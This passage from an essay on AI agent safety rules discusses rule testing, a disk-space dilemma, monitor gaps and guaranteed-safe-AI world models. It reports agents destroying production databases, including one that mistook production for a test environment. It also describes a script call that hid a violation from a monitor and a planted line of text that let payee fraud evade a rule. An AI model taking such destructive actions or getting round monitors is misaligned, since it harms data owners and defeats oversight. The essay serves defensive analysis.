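Grigorev had a warning before the accident: Terraform began to create infrastructure that already existed. Cancelling that command prevented immediate harm, but the missing state file later contributed to the deletion. Engineers would find many such warnings in a log of cancelled and blocked commands. Kekatos and colleagues found that the benchmark recordings they studied rarely include approvals and never include timestamps. A program therefore can't check those recordings against a rule such as "the user must have agreed within the past 24 hours". The researchers propose a standard log format with twelve fields.

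After correcting a rule, developers need to test more than the case that exposed the error. For each policy gap, Choi and colleagues wrote three more tasks: a simpler version, one with a different customer or product, and one with added complications. The maintainers of τ³-bench, the successor to τ²-bench, revised individual tasks and left the policy unchanged. Cao found that the maintainers had given opposite answers to two tasks under the same clause, allowing the upgrade workaround in one and refusing it in the other.

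*ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes another rule system, recommends having independent people write scenarios and using mutation testing, in which engineers deliberately add errors to the rules to see whether the tests detect them. Grigorev also began testing his backups, which he had assumed would survive. A program now restores a copy of the database every night and runs a query on it.

### An agent that has to free disk space

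Suppose an operator gives an agent two instructions: never delete production data, and free disk space when a service is failing. A service's disk has 5 GB left and fills at 10 GB an hour, so the service will stop in 30 minutes, but the engineer on call will take an hour to answer.

A first version of the data rule might be:

- **Event:** the agent is about to run a delete command.
- **Condition:** the file is in the "production" folder.
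- **Response:** stop.

This rule has several errors. The folder stands in for production data, but customers' uploads may be stored elsewhere. The event doesn't cover overwriting a file, shortening how long the system keeps backups, or deleting a whole cloud volume. The rule also assumes that the agent has correctly identified the system it is connected to. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test environment and destroyed a database, and that backups saved only part of the data. Finally, if the agent stops, the service fails half an hour later.

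The operator also has to rank the two instructions and any spending limit. The table shows what each available action would cost before the engineer answers.

| Action | Production data deleted (GB) | Outage (minutes) | Money spent ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete old customer uploads | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Stop and wait | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Rent a larger disk | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Clear a 15 GB cache, then ask | 0 | 0 | 0 |

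Clearing the cache, which the system can rebuild, leaves 20 GB free, enough for two hours. This is the best choice under any ranking, so tests with a full cache provide no information about the ranking. If another team later moves the cache to a different disk and the agent may not spend money, it can only wait or delete the uploads. An agent that ranks protecting data above preventing outages will wait, while one with the opposite ranking will delete the uploads.

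A rule that the agent must never delete data might cause the loss of more valuable data than it protects. For example, a 30-minute outage would prevent the service from saving 5 GB of new data, but the agent might be able to prevent this loss by deleting 5 GB of expired uploads. The operator has to decide in advance whether to allow that deletion.

A better rule would apply to any call that removes or overwrites stored data or shortens its retention period. The agent could proceed only if the target is on a list of files that the system can rebuild and a separate check confirms which system the agent is connected to. Otherwise, the software would block the call, rent more disk space up to a set price, and send the engineer the list of files, the date of the last tested backup and the time remaining. The backup date matters because a permanently deleted file can't be recovered without a backup,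 as Vanlightly notes in *Remediation*.

Lists of permitted actions tend to block too much. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Progent, a system that uses such lists, flagged 47 of 80 harmless runs. Mistaken refusals matter less here because renting a larger disk gives the engineer time to correct them.

### Where the comparison with cars weakens

A robotaxi company can restrict its cars to mapped streets and suitable weather. Tiffany and colleagues argue that a general agent's only fixed purpose is to do what the user asks, which is too broad for a useful fixed policy. Operators can narrow what an agent does by removing tools or permissions, as Grigorev did when he stopped letting agents execute Terraform commands, but this makes the agent less general.

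An agent's actions are also more open-ended than steering and braking. In one run, VIGIL missed a violation because its monitor detected only the agent's call to a script. The script created an unencrypted archive and immediately deleted the original file, without the required integrity check. The terms used in rules for agents are also vaguer. Engineers can define a collision by distance, but whether an email causes "harm" depends on who reads it and what they do next. Even ordinary words can lead to errors. VIGIL's translation of a rule about *bulk* changes to a calendar omitted the word "bulk", so the monitor flagged an agent for rescheduling a single event.

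Attackers make the rate of rare failures much harder to estimate. The mileage calculation for Cruise assumed that dangerous events occur independently at a constant rate, but someone who discovers a loophole in an agent's rules can trigger it repeatedly. Kekatos and colleagues tested a rule that checked where a payee's details had come from. A single planted line of text made a simple version of the rule miss 94–99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Linking the details to the specific lookup that produced them closed this loophole. The attacker may also be the user, and Sapien does not judge whether a request is harmful.

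No common reporting requirement covers agent accidents the way NHTSA's order covers crashes. The Replit, Terraform and PocketOS accidents became known because people affected by them wrote about them online. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security vendor Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from that count without knowing how many accidents went unreported and how many tasks agents performed.

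Agents are easier to test safely than cars. Li and colleagues replaced real commands with harmless substitutes that only recorded what the agent tried to do, so engineers could run the disk-space example thousands of times without risking any data.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes going beyond individual rules to a quantitative guarantee for the whole system. The proposal combines a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that establishes whether the system meets the specification in that model. In Jackson and Zave's terms, these correspond to the environment assumptions E, the requirement R, and the check that R follows from E and the system's behaviour.

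The main objection is that nobody can describe the world well enough. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists the approach as a research aim but says that suitable world models "remain challenging to construct". Suppose a verifier proves that the chance of serious harm is at most one in a million per task, but there is a 1% chance that the world model omits an important way of causing harm. Without knowing how likely the omitted harm is, one can conclude only that the overall risk is at most about 1%.

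According to the 2024 proposal, the world model need not be complete. It needs only the detail that the specification requires, and where possible it should overestimate what could happen. The proposal also allows several models instead of one, although this helps only if at least one includes the danger that the others miss. Overestimating also has a drawback. In RSS, for example, allowing for a car ahead that stops instantly makes the required gap much longer.

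Others hope that AI systems can learn the models. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that refine a predictive model from experience while building a symbolic version that a verifier can analyse. But *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, warns that accurate predictions alone do not establish safety, because errors in observation, memory, planning or feedback can still lead to unsafe decisions.

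The objection is more serious for some specifications than for others. Guaranteeing that no call from an agent can delete the live database mostly requires a model of access permissions, which are software that people wrote and can inspect. This looks achievable with existing methods. A guarantee that none of the agent's messages will lead to serious harm requires a model of how every recipient might react, and none of these works offers an adequate one.
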